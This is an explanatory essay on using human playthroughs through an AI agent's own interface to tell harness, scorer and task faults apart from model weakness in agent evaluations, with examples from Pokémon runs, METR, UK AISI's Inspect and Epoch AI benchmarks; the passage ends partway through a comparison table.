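# Human playthroughs through the agent's own interface as a check on AI agent evaluations

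## Why a failed agent run has more than one explanation

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model works toward a goal over many steps, picking an action, receiving the result and picking again. The model only turns text or images into a reply, so other software has to present the task and carry out the reply. Companies and researchers test agents by counting how many tasks they complete, such as repairing software, booking a flight on a mock website or finishing a video game. People usually treat this count as a measure of the model, but if the other software is broken, the agent can fail in much the same way as it would with a weak model.

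One way to tell the two cases apart is to give a person the same information and commands as the model and see whether they can do the task. What this kind of run can test depends on where in the software a failure can begin.

### One step of a small game

In an invented text game, a house has a kitchen, a hall and a locked cellar, and the task is to get into the cellar. The agent has just given the command to open the kitchen drawer.

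The game records that the drawer is now open and that there is a brass key in it. The game is the *environment*, the place where the task happens. For other agents, the environment is a computer or a simulation. A separate program, the *harness*, turns some of what the game has recorded into a text called the *observation*: "Kitchen. The drawer is open. In it: a brass key. Exits: hall." The harness adds the observation to the instructions and a record of earlier steps, then sends this prompt to the *model*, the trained AI system that receives text or images and produces a reply.

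The model replies with a sentence of reasoning and a last line, "ACTION: take brass key". The harness looks for a line that begins with "ACTION:", because the instructions specify this *action format*, the exact form a command must have for the harness to carry it out. It passes the rest of the line to the game, which moves the key from the drawer to the player's pocket. Then the *scorer*, a short piece of code, checks whether the player is in the cellar. The player is not, so the scorer records the task as unfinished, and the next step begins.

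The observations and the action format together make up the *interface*. A player who has only the interface knows nothing else about the house.

Memory limits make failures on long tasks harder to explain. A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once (its *context window*), and after a few hundred steps the history no longer fits. The harness then drops old steps or replaces them with a summary (*compaction*). If the summary omits the brass key, the model may search the kitchen again.

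Real harnesses follow the same pattern. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) describes the seven-step loop behind a livestream in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. The software takes a screenshot and reads data from the game's memory, draws a grid over the image, and sends both to the model. The model answers directly or calls a specialized helper. The software then works out which button to press, presses it, waits for the game to update, and starts again. Roughly every 100 actions, it replaces the old messages with a summary.

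Because so much software sits between the model and the task, a score reflects the whole system. Anthropic writes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together."

### Rival explanations of a zero

Suppose the run ends after 300 steps and the agent's score is zero. Several quite different stories fit that result.

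- **The model is weak.** Every observation is correct and every command works, but the model walks back and forth between kitchen and hall until the steps run out.
- **The harness garbles commands.** It passes on only the first two words, so "take brass key" reaches the game as "take brass", and the game has no object called "brass".
- **The interface leaves out needed information.** The cellar has a number lock and the code is on the kitchen wall, but the harness describes only objects and exits.
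- **The task is unsolvable.** The designer put the only key inside the cellar.
- **The scorer misses a correct result.** The player climbs in through a garden hatch, and the scorer checks only whether the cellar door is unlocked.

A *harness fault* is an error in the harness, the environment or the scorer that lowers the agent's score for reasons other than the model's ability. The garbled command, the key in the cellar and the narrow scorer are all harness faults. The missing code is harder to classify, because it may be an oversight or the designer may have withheld it to test whether the model could manage without it. A *blocking fault* makes success impossible or nearly so. An *intermittent fault* appears only in some runs or on some paths, as it would if the house had several keys and only one had a two-word name.

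Professional evaluations have such faults too. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic gives one figure for all the changes together, so readers can't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new harness.

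Anthropic's list also includes smaller cases. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an agent could fail because the tests required its script to be at a file path that wasn't in the task instructions. The evaluation group METR found that the instructions for some of its own tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grading required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

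A fault in a harness can hurt some models more than others, so testing models in the same harness does not guarantee a fair comparison. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* gives an example from Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared.

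Sometimes the score alone suggests a problem with the task. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is most often broken. This rule is useful for scores of zero, but it would not have helped with the 42%, which looks like an ordinary score for a mediocre agent.

### The person as a control

A control is an extra run added to an experiment to rule out a rival explanation of the main result. When a patient's virus test comes back negative, a laboratory can run the same kit on a sample known to contain the virus. If that sample also tests negative, the kit is faulty and the patient's result doesn't show whether the patient has the virus.

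A *human playthrough control* follows the same reasoning. A person takes the model's place, using the agent's observations and action format, to test whether the set-up allows success. In the house game, the person reads the same line about the drawer and types "ACTION: take brass key". If the harness drops the third word, the person gets stuck at the drawer too. If the harness works and the model was just weak, the person should reach the cellar within a dozen steps. The comparison with the virus sample is loose, because a person can enter the loop at several points and some faults affect only a model.

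Anthropic recommends creating a reference solution for each task, a known working output that passes every check. It shows that the task is solvable and that the scorer accepts a correct answer, but it doesn't test the interface, as a human playthrough does. Whoever writes the solution may have read the game's source code, and a list of correct commands sent straight to the game would open the cellar even if the harness had left out every mention of a key.

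People also play through benchmarks to set a *human baseline*, which is easy to confuse with a check of the agent's interface. A human baseline measures how well people do a task, using any interface, for comparison with models. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the opening of Pokémon Emerald. Its top human speedrunner reached the first gym, an early milestone, in 18 minutes, and average players needed 1 hour 22 minutes. The fastest model in the organizers' own harness averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes.

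Those times show how fast people are, but if the players used an ordinary console, the times would be the same whether or not the agents' harness worked. The agents received video frames and a few facts about their team, and the game kept running while the model computed its reply, so some of the gap is probably waiting time rather than poor play. A control, unlike a baseline of human skill, tests whether the set-up permits success. One study can provide both if its players use the agent's interface and the researchers record how well they do. A report that "humans score 90%" on an agent benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what interface those humans used.

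### Pokémon through different harnesses

Pokémon made the problem public. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it promoted the model's progress in Pokémon Red, and an Anthropic employee, David Hershey, ran a livestream of Claude playing. By April, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in the almost identical Pokémon Blue, with about 68,000 actions against Claude's 215,000. Julian Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, compared the harnesses and concluded that the runs could not answer the question in his title. Both supplied screenshots with extra markings, data from the game's memory, and a second copy of the model as a critic. They differed in other ways:

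| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the map | Coordinate grid over the screenshot | More detailed labels, and a minimap in text form |
| Finding a route | A tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Mostly the model's own button presses; from April 14, a second copy of Gemini to plan routes |
| Development | Refined before the stream began | Altered during the run |

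Even close observers disagreed about which harness gave more help. Bradshaw thought Claude's route-finding tool was arguably better. A commenter replied that Gemini's could plan a path halfway across a map, while Claude's reached only what was on the screen. Gemini's developer, Joel Zhang, attributed Gemini's lead to a "better framework". *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which he later co-wrote, also attributes the whole project's completed games to repeated human refinement of the harness.

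The obvious remedy is to run different models in the same harness. In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous friend of Bradshaw's tried this with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and was no longer convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. The harness still needed adjusting for each model. For example, o3 did not consistently read game text that arrived as the result of a tool call, so the friend moved the text into a separate message.

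Researchers can also hold the model fixed and change the harness. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with four simpler games, adding a memory of recent moves and a description of the board. In Candy Crush, o3's score rose from 106 to 647. Random moves averaged about 117, so anyone who had seen only the score without these additions would have concluded that o3 played no better than chance. In the number puzzle 2048, its score barely changed, from 128.2 to 128.0. These are single runs of a model that is now old, but the gain in Candy Crush is too large to ignore.

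The PokéAgent organizers varied both the model and the harness. Karten and colleagues found that models without a harness completed effectively none of the Pokémon Emerald route, and that models which finished it in the organizers' harness lost track of their progress in harnesses built for programming. Such a comparison can separate the model's contribution from the harness's, but it can miss a fault that all the harnesses share, because that fault lowers every score.

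Models have since come to need less help. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness. According to Anthropic's caption to a video of the run, the model played from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. A model's success can serve as a substitute for a human control here, because once any player has finished the game through an interface, a fault that blocks progress is an unlikely reason for the next player's failure. It is less settled what the success shows about the model. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze accepts the result but doubts that the ability behind it is the one most people imagine.

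Other victories still involve a lot of help. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that Jev, which is not a language model, won by choosing from a list of options while Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the project's developer, Mathiesen, acknowledges that Jev depended on a guide to determine where to go next.

The Claude models' long struggle with Victory Road, a cave near the end of Pokémon Red where the player must push boulders onto floor switches, shows what a human control could have contributed. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reached the cave but did not get through it. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), which Bradshaw edited and posted for a friend, attributes this to the models being unable to see the switches. A commenter who had watched the runs disagreed, writing that Opus 4.6 did notice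 the odd tile and sometimes guessed that it was a switch, but often dismissed it as decoration, which is a failure of reasoning. Hershey then added a tool for zooming in on the screenshot, and Opus 4.7 finished the game, though it could see the switches without zooming. The new harness also let the model press more buttons per turn, and the essay does not report any run of the older models on that harness.

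The agent may have missed the switch because of poor vision, poor reasoning or an unclear picture, and each would need a different fix. A person could have checked whether the picture was unclear in an afternoon, by looking for the switch from that spot in the cave using the same screenshots the harness sent to the agent. If the person could find the switch, the screenshots contained enough information to locate it.

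## Choosing where the person enters the agent's loop

A person who takes the model's place has to join the agent's loop at some point, and the run tests only the software that stands between that point and the task. In simplified code, the loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    messages    = build_prompt(instructions, memory, observation)
    reply       = model(messages)
    command     = parse(reply)
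    result      = run_tool(command)
    observation = describe(result)
    memory      = update(memory, reply, observation)
```

The *parser* is the part of the harness that finds the command in the model's reply. A *tool* is a function that carries out one kind of command, such as running a line in a terminal or clicking a point on the screen. In the house game, the parser finds the "ACTION:" line, and the only tool sends the command to the game.

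The person can enter at the *model call*, where they read `messages` and type the `reply`, or at the *tool level*, where they supply a finished `command`. They can also bypass the loop and work directly in the *environment*, using its own screen or terminal.

Where the person enters the loop can change whether the tester blames the model or the harness. Suppose the parser drops the third word of "take brass key". A person who types raw replies gets stuck, as the model did. A person who picks "take" and "brass key" from two menus bypasses the parser and reaches the cellar, so the tester blames the model for a score of zero that the harness caused. If the fault is that the harness never mentions the code on the kitchen wall, both players get stuck, provided they see only the agent's observations. A person playing in the game's own window can read the code and doesn't get stuck.

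*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists five things a harness defines at a minimum: the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top), the available actions, the encoding of observations, the policy for the context window and the rule for ending a run. A person who enters at the model call is subject to all five, but one who enters in the environment may be subject to none.

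### At the model call

The tester replaces the `model` function in the loop with one that asks a person:

```
function person_model(messages, tool_descriptions):
    for message in messages:
        show(message.role, message.content)
    show(tool_descriptions)
    reply = read_typed_text()
    log(messages, reply)
    return reply
```

The rest of the harness runs as usual. The stand-in must pass on the person's input unchanged. If the person types "ACTON: take brass key", the harness should receive the misspelling, because the tester also needs to know whether the harness returns a useful error message or silently drops the command.

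Many harnesses now use tool calling instead of searching for a line of text. The model's provider converts the output into a structured message, with a tool name and arguments in JSON format, before the harness receives it. The person then types the name and the JSON, and the stand-in wraps them in the structure the provider would have sent. This tests how the harness handles a call, but it can't test the conversion, which happens on the provider's servers.

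Cua, a company that makes software for agents that operate computers, built a ready-made version. According to Cua's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the tester starts a small web server and sets the agent's model to `"human/human"` instead of the name of an AI model:

```
agent = ComputerAgent(model="human/human", tools=[computer])
```

Each time the agent needs a reply, a pending request appears on a web page. The person opens it, decides what to do and sends the action back. Cua lists manual testing of tools and environments among the uses of this setup. *When Agents Need Human Wisdom* (Bonacci, 2025) suggests asking the person to reproduce an agent's failed login to find where the automation breaks.

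Cua's setting is only partly a test of raw replies. The person receives the request at the point where a model would, so the code that prepares it runs. But the page lets the person click on the screenshot or type into fields, and Bonacci describes the tool calls it supports as following OpenAI's standard format. A person who clicks a button doesn't write the coordinates, and so can't get them wrong in the ways a model might. Cua also allows a combined setting, in which a model locates the elements on the screen and the person chooses among them. That setting is unsuitable for a control, because that model's mistakes would count against the interface.

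Anyone starting now should also know that Cua has stopped maintaining `cua-agent`, the package that contains this agent. Existing installations still work.

A person standing in for the model can also work outside the harness. Most harnesses reach their model over the internet, at an address in a settings file. vibe-agi's *Human*, an open-source program, accepts requests in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format at its own address and shows them to a person in a browser. The tester changes the address, access key and model name in the harness's settings but not its code. The developers have tested this with the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, including runs in which a command failed and the session recovered.

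With the same program, a person can easily end up at a lower entry point. They can answer in text, use panels that build common commands, or edit files in their own copy of the project and let the software turn the edits into tool calls. Someone who edits files this way is working much as they would in their own editor, even though every message passes through the model's address. For a control, the tester should tell the person which of these features to use.

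A person could also stand in for the model in Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI, when an agent built with other software runs inside Inspect, the framework intercepts the agent's requests to OpenAI and redirects them to whichever model is being tested. A person registered as that model would receive the same requests.

People type slowly, so a harness may time out before they finish replying. In April 2026 Meridian Labs, which maintains a package for running coding agents inside Inspect, raised Codex's time limit for streamed OpenAI replies from five minutes to 60. Reading a long first prompt can easily take more than five minutes, so the tester should check the harness's limit for streamed replies before the session.

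### At the tool level

Here the person chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, usually in a form, and the software passes on the finished call. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a framework that gives many benchmarks a common interface. A form would only need to pass the tool name and JSON arguments to the framework's `step` function, which returns the observation, a reward and indicators of whether the episode has ended.

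A good form prevents invalid input, which makes it pleasant to use but weakens the test. The menu offers only tools that exist, the number field doesn't accept letters, and the submit button stays grey until every required field has a value. The person therefore never learns what the harness does with a misspelled tool name, a missing argument or two commands in one reply.

Forms can also hide the rule for ending a run. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* gives a minimal agent loop in which the harness carries out any tool calls in a reply and ends the run if there are none. In a loop like that, a model that writes out a plan without calling a tool can end its own run by accident and score zero. A person typing raw replies may discover this by making the same mistake on the first step, which a form that always sends a tool call would prevent.

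METR's evaluation software, Vivaria, has a built-in way for people to choose an agent's next action, according to METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024). METR's *How to run an agent on a task* documents an option for human input on certain actions, which works only if the agent's code requests it. Vivaria also supports agents in which a model proposes several actions and one is then chosen. If the person only chooses from that list, the result still depends partly on the model, and the person may fail because the model never proposed the right action.

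Entering at this level loses nothing when an agent outputs actions directly instead of writing text, because there is no parser for the person to bypass. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), for example, describes a game for several trained agents, with a play mode in which a person overwrites one agent's action at every step.

Two arrangements resemble tool-level runs but may not qualify. Inspect lets an operator interrupt a running agent and send it advice, but the model still chooses the actions, so this isn't a human playthrough. People also sometimes play through a chat window, as in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. That counts as a tool-level run only if the typed text went through the agent's parser.

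### In the environment

At this entry point the person does the task with their own hands and usually their own software. Inspect supports it with an agent named `human_cli`. UK AISI's *Human Agent* gives this command for one task from InterCode, a set of hacking challenges:

```
inspect eval inspect_evals/gdm_intercode_ctf \
    --sample-id 44 --solver human_cli
```

Inspect starts the same sandbox (an isolated computer for the task) that a model would get. It shows the person the task description and how to log in, either by terminal or through the code editor VS Code. The person works as they like, with extra commands to reread the instructions, pause the clock and submit an answer. The same scorer that grades models then grades the answer.

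The person and the model share the task data, the sandbox and the scorer, but not the loop or the tools. In InterCode, a model sends code to Bash and Python tools and gets the output back as a message. If the Bash tool cut off long output just before the relevant line, a person scrolling through a normal terminal would still see that line and wouldn't notice that the model couldn't.

Vivaria has a similar manual mode. `viv run` starts a task with an agent, while `viv task start` opens the task without one. According to METR's *How to start a task environment*, the person then logs in with `viv task ssh --user agent`, reads `instructions.txt`, does the task, and grades the answer from outside the environment with `viv task score`. METR uses this mode for quality checks and human baselines. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR has since moved its own evaluations to Inspect, and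 METR's *Vivaria* recommends Inspect for new projects.

Even in the same sandbox, a person may have different permissions from the agent. The source code in METR's *viv CLI* shows that `viv task ssh` logs the person in as root, the administrator account, unless they ask for another user. A person who forgets `--user agent` can open files that may be closed to the agent, and so would miss a permissions fault that stops every run. *Task Development Environment for Vivaria*, an add-on for task writers, advertises a closer match between the environment where they test a task and the one where agents run it. The project describes the folders as "basically identical" apart from hidden files, and keeps a list of other differences.

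In January 2026 Meridian Labs added a "centaur mode", in which Claude Code or Codex works alongside the person in `human_cli`. This may be a sensible way to measure how well people do with AI help, but a success in this mode doesn't show that a person could do the task alone.

Even when a person and an agent both play a game by keyboard and mouse, their controls can differ. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that receives video frames from a game, with no privileged information, and acts by keyboard and mouse. But the model writes structured text, which a parser converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements of fixed sizes. A person at a real keyboard skips the parser and moves the mouse freely. If a door needed a finer mouse movement than the agent's format allows, the person would open it without noticing that the agent couldn't.

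METR's change of software shows that the parts a terminal player skips can affect scores. METR ran the same tasks with five models in both Vivaria and Inspect, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. For o3, the estimated time horizon (roughly, how long humans take on tasks the model completes half the time) was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Both estimates are highly uncertain, and only three individual tasks showed a significant difference. Still, METR considers this reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. A person at a terminal would have seen nearly the same task in both systems, so their result could not have revealed the difference.

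### Instructions hidden in the solver

In Inspect, the *solver* is the component that attempts a task. For a model, it includes the agent's loop and often some of the instructions. Choosing `human_cli` replaces the solver, so any instructions inside it are lost. UK AISI therefore requires the task's data to contain the full instructions, and warns that many existing tasks may not meet this requirement. It gives the InterCode challenges as an example of an evaluation that had to be changed before people could attempt it with `human_cli`.

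The example prompt that Inspect Evals' *InterCode* now prints begins with the objective, which is to find a hidden string, the flag, in the form `picoCTF{...}`. One sentence then identifies the file that contains the flag. A person who received only that sentence would not know what a flag looks like. They might submit the right string in the wrong form, or give up, and the tester would report a broken task even though the control itself had caused the failure.

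So the boundary between the task and the harness depends partly on where a programmer happened to put a piece of text. A reader can't tell from the words "same dataset, same sandbox, same scorer" whether the person got all the instructions the model did.

InterCode still has text that only the model sees. Its system prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step about each action. In April 2026 the maintainers changed the default agent, which also changed the message a model receives when it stops without calling a tool. The message now includes a reminder to submit an answer, which, according to Inspect Evals, "may bias models toward earlier submission." That change would not have affected a person using `human_cli`. The model also reads the tool descriptions, and a wrong description can mislead it without affecting someone who types Bash commands directly.

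To find instructions missing from what the person will read, the tester can save the complete first request to the model and compare the two line by line. The tester can then move any missing instruction into the task data or give it to the person separately. The problem doesn't arise when the person enters at the model call, as long as the stand-in shows the whole request.

### Which components each entry point tests

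The loop at the start of this section has seven parts that can fail. The *observation writer* (`describe` in the code) turns the environment's state into text or images, the *prompt builder* assembles the messages, and the *memory manager* selects what to keep, drop or summarize. The others are the parser, the tools, the environment and the scorer.

| Component | Model call, with typed raw replies | Tool level, with a form | Environment, with the person's own tools |
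|---|---|---|---|
| Observation writer | Yes | Only if the form shows the agent's observation | No |
| Prompt builder | Yes | Only if the form shows the full prompt | No; the person sees only the task description |
| Memory manager | Yes, if the run is long enough to trigger it | Only if the form shows the shortened history | No |
| Parser | Yes, except any conversion by the provider | No | No |
| Tools | Yes, those the person uses | Yes, those the person uses | No |
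| Environment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sandbox and user account match |
| Scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" means that the component takes part in the run, so a fault in it can show up, but only for the commands the person gave and the places they visited. For the scorer, "yes" also assumes that the official scorer grades the run, rather than a colleague looking at the screen. In the memory row, "yes" means little unless the person's memory and time are matched to the agent's, because people remember what the harness has dropped.

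Cua's web page belongs in the model-call column for the prompt builder, but is closer to the tool-level column for the parser.

### When a cheaper entry point is enough

Putting a person in place of the model call takes more work, mainly for the player. The setup is a dozen lines of code or a changed address, but the player has to read long messages and write exact commands, perhaps for hundreds of steps. A skilled programmer who could fix a bug in 20 minutes with their own editor may need an afternoon to do it by typing JSON.

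Having a person work directly in the environment is enough when the doubt is about the task. It can show that a solution exists, that the written instructions suffice and that the scorer accepts a correct answer reached in an ordinary way. For a new task, this check should come first, before anyone pays for agent runs, because there is little point in testing the parser if an expert with a normal terminal can't solve the task. It may also be enough when models regularly finish other tasks in the same harness with the same tools. The shared parts then work at least some of the time, so a zero on one new task suggests that the problem is in that task.

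Having the person enter at the tool level is enough when the tester can check the parser from the logs. If the harness records both the model's replies and the commands it extracted from them, the tester can compare the two for the failed run to see whether the parser changed anything. If every command matches, making a person type raw replies for hours adds little to the explanation of that run, though another model might still write replies that the parser can't handle.

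Neither of the easier options is enough when the suspected problem is in the model's input. For example, playing Pokémon Red on a handheld console would not have shown whether the Victory Road switches were visible in the agent's screenshots.

A mixed session is often the best compromise on a long task. The person types raw replies until they have used every tool once and made at least one deliberate mistake, then switches to a form that shows the full messages and finishes the task. This tests the parser briefly and the rest of the loop at length. The tester should record the step where they switched, because the session would miss a parser fault that appears only later in the run.

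## Matching what the person sees, knows and may do

The entry point determines which software takes part in the run, but the person and the agent can still differ in how sharp an image they see, what they already know about the task and how long they may think. Any of these differences can spoil the comparison. In the house game, a person might type raw replies through the agent's own parser, but the playthrough would prove little if a colleague had already mentioned the garden hatch to them.

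People and models differ too much for a tester to match the agent's conditions exactly, so it helps to ask whom each difference favours. If the person has an advantage, their success shows less, because the agent may have failed for lack of that advantage. Their failure likewise shows less if they had a handicap. But someone who gets stuck despite a sharper picture and unlimited time gives better evidence of a fault than someone who gets stuck on equal terms.

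### The Atari tester

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) compared an agent from the AI company DeepMind with a professional games tester on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The agent had learned to play from the screen image and the score. The tester used the same emulator (a program that imitates the console) at the normal 60 frames a second, with the sound off because the agent had none, and could not pause, save or reload. After about two hours of practice on each game, the tester played around 20 scored rounds of at most five minutes each. The agent's rounds had the same time limit.

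Before a frame reached the agent, software removed the colour and shrank the image from the console's 160 by 210 pixels to 84 by 84. The paper describes no such treatment of the tester's screen. The agent also chose a new action only on every fourth frame, and it had about 38 days' worth of game time to learn each game.

On one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the tester averaged 4,367 points and the agent zero. Mnih and colleagues wanted a human baseline, and the tester's score works as one. It would have been a weak control, because the tester played from the full colour picture and so couldn't show that the agent's small grey one contained enough information. The evidence that the picture was probably not the problem came from later agents, which scored on this game from similarly reduced images.

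### The text and pictures on the screen

An agent's observations are often unpleasant for people to read. A web page may reach the model as thousands of lines listing every button and link, and a game may send its whole state as JSON after every move. The tester can show the person the same text or reformat it to make it readable.

Many faults, such as table columns that have run together or a long page that stops mid-sentence, are visible only in the literal text. A tidy layout can hide them and add faults of its own. For example, if the harness writes "In it: <brass key>" and the tester's web page treats the angle brackets as HTML, the browser displays only "In it:" and the person misses a key that the agent could see.

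Models get through long, messy text much faster than people do. If a person overlooks one line in a page of 40,000 characters, that doesn't show that a model would overlook it too, and after a hundred such pages the person will be skimming.

A reasonable compromise is to let the layout change how the text characters look, but not which ones appear or in what order. This allows larger type, line breaks and boxes, but rules out summaries and pictures of cards in place of their text. Colour is a borderline case, because colouring every object name saves the player some searching. The tester should also keep the literal version one click away and have the player use it for the first few steps.

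For images, the main thing to match is size. Many harnesses shrink screenshots before sending them, and some model providers shrink them again on arrival. Halving a screenshot's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, which can make small print unreadable. The tester can save the image from the outgoing request, apply the provider's published size limit if there is one, and show the person the result. Enlarging that image on a big monitor is harmless because it adds no detail, but opening the original gives the person an advantage unless the agent has a tool for zooming into it.

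If the person fails with the reduced image, someone else can look at the original of only the picture in doubt. If the second person finds the switch or reads the label at once, the low resolution probably caused the failure.

### Instructions and reference material

The person should read the agent's full instructions, including the dull parts. As the InterCode example showed, one missing sentence about the answer format can make a sound task look broken.

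People also need some information that the agent doesn't, such as how to log in and when they will get paid. This belongs on a separate sheet, which the tester should keep with the results because hints about the task tend to end up on it. Even friendly advice such as "Remember to look in every room" helps the person with the task in a way the agent wasn't helped, if the agent's prompt doesn't contain it.

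Answering the person's questions during the session also gives them information the agent never had. If they ask whether "hatch" means a window, the tester can decline to answer and write down the question, since it may point to unclear instructions.

If the agent can open a rulebook or search a manual, the person should get the same files by the same route. An illustrated PDF isn't equivalent to its extracted text, because extraction may lose the diagrams and scramble the tables.

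The model's knowledge from training is harder to match. A current model has learned thousands of terminal commands and was probably trained on walkthroughs of any famous game. It's better to recruit a person who already has the general skills, but where that isn't possible, the tester can give a less experienced person a manual. Giving the person a walkthrough of the specific task is risky even if the model was trained on one, because it may supply the fact that the interface leaves out, such as the cellar code.

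### Notes, time and practice

The tester can show the person the agent's shortened history and allow notes only through the agent's own note-taking tool, but can't make them forget details the history has dropped, such as a brass key they saw earlier. A stricter method is a relay, in which a new person takes over when the harness shortens the history and sees only the messages the agent would have at that point. A relay needs several players and a lot of patience, so it makes sense only when the tester suspects the memory manager is at fault. In most other cases, the tester can let one person play on and record their memory as an advantage over the agent.

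The step limit is easy to match, and there is rarely a good reason not to. If the agent had 300 steps, the person gets 300, and a mistyped command counts as a step if it would have counted for the agent. For a first look at a new task, a tester might lift the limit to see whether success is possible, then check how many steps the person needed.

Clock time is harder to match. If the environment waits for the player, as the house does, a person's slow typing hardly matters and they can take as long as they like. If it doesn't wait, the delay before each command is part of the task. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had AI systems play StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game. Older models tended to play it as if it were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. The most successful system won all 18 of its games with an average of 12.6 actions a minute, or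 about one every five seconds.

A person at an ordinary keyboard would act much more often than that. The tester has three ways to deal with it:

- Pause the game while the player decides. The run then tests whether the observations and commands are good enough, apart from speed.
- Let the game run and let the person act freely. This is the easiest option, but it gives the person an advantage in speed.
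- Let the game run and hold back each of the person's commands by the agent's usual delay. If a good player keeps losing under this rule and wins without it, the delay is what makes the game unwinnable.

People spend most of their first hour with an unfamiliar interface learning where things are, so a failure in that hour reflects their inexperience more than any fault in the harness. Letting them practise on a different task in the same harness easily solves this. Practice on the task itself can give them an advantage over the agent, which usually starts every attempt with no memory of the last one. A person on a fifth attempt already knows, for example, which drawer holds the key. If the agent carries notes from one attempt to the next, the person should have the same number of attempts.

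### Internet access, pay and giving up

The simplest rule is that the person may use the internet if the agent can. Human baselines sometimes follow a different rule. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition it held at MIT, in which about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 very hard questions. That suits a test of what skilled people can do with ordinary resources. In a playthrough meant to check the agent's interface, however, an open browser lets the person look up information the interface should have provided.

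Asking players not to search the web is easy, but the tester then has to trust them. Blocking internet access or recording the screen is safer. Many players now have an AI assistant open all day, so a ban on search engines should explicitly mention AI assistants.

An agent will usually keep going until it succeeds, meets its own stopping rule or reaches a limit, but people get bored. A flat fee rewards them for quitting early, and hourly pay alone gives them no reason to finish. Hourly pay with a bonus for success avoids both problems, though a large bonus makes looking up the answer more tempting.

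The tester should decide before the session when it will end. Otherwise, the tester may give extra time to a player who seems close, or stop a frustrated player who was about to solve the task. If the player gives up, the result should be recorded as, for example, "gave up at step 120", because giving up doesn't show that the task is impossible.

### Developer, newcomer or expert

The developer who wrote the task is the easiest player to find and the quickest to finish. They already know the solution, so their run tests only whether a player can carry it out. This can expose a parser that drops the third word of a command, but it doesn't reveal missing information. For example, a developer who remembers the cellar code will type it without noticing that no observation contained it. One remedy is to make the developer cite the line in the prompt or observations that justified each command,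 which would show that the code was missing.

Newcomers have only what is on the screen to go on, so their playthroughs test whether the instructions and observations are sufficient. Their failures are harder to interpret, particularly on technical tasks, because a person who has never used a terminal will fail a hacking challenge however good the interface is.

For such tasks the best player is an expert in the subject who has never seen the task, because they have roughly the model's background and none of the developer's inside knowledge. But a single expert's result can mislead. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* reports how five rated chess players did on a set of 20 puzzles. The player rated 2265 solved 10, while the one rated 2035 solved 15, as many as the player rated 2400. If Epoch had tested only the 2265 player, it might have concluded that the puzzles were harder than they are.

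Experts pose another problem when they know the subject in a different form. Someone who has played a board game at a table for years may follow the printed rules where the computer version differs. They can then fail for reasons unrelated to the harness, but they are also much more likely than a newcomer to notice when a rule is wrong in the computer version.

For most purposes the developer should play first, so that nobody is paid to find basic faults such as a command that doesn't work. An outsider can play next. This should be a newcomer if the task needs only common sense, and an expert if it needs more than that.

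### Epoch AI's board-game study

EBR-bench is an Epoch AI benchmark that tests whether models get better at an unfamiliar game by playing it repeatedly and taking notes. The game is Earthborne Rangers, in which the player explores a wilderness with a deck of 24 cards. One playthrough covers the first five in-game days, offers 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure and needs very little spatial reasoning. These traits also help when comparing models with people, since the models are unlikely to have memorized the game and don't need strong visual skills to play it.

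At first, the human standard was one experienced player's memory of a recent playthrough with 20 of the 21 objectives, as reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026). For people new to the game, the report gave only a rough guess of zero to eight objectives on the first try.

A proper study followed from July 15 to August 15, 2026. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how its staff recruited 15 people from their personal and professional networks, with varying experience of the game. Two dropped out early, and the published results exclude them. The others played under conditions "as similar to the AI agents as possible":

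| Condition | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Text from the game engine | Text from the same engine on a private website, with boxes around card information and some keywords in colour |
| Information | Short rulebook in the prompt; full rulebook, glossary, interface guide, card lookup and map | The same, as far as possible |
| Memory | Notes, plus whatever survives compaction | Their own memory |
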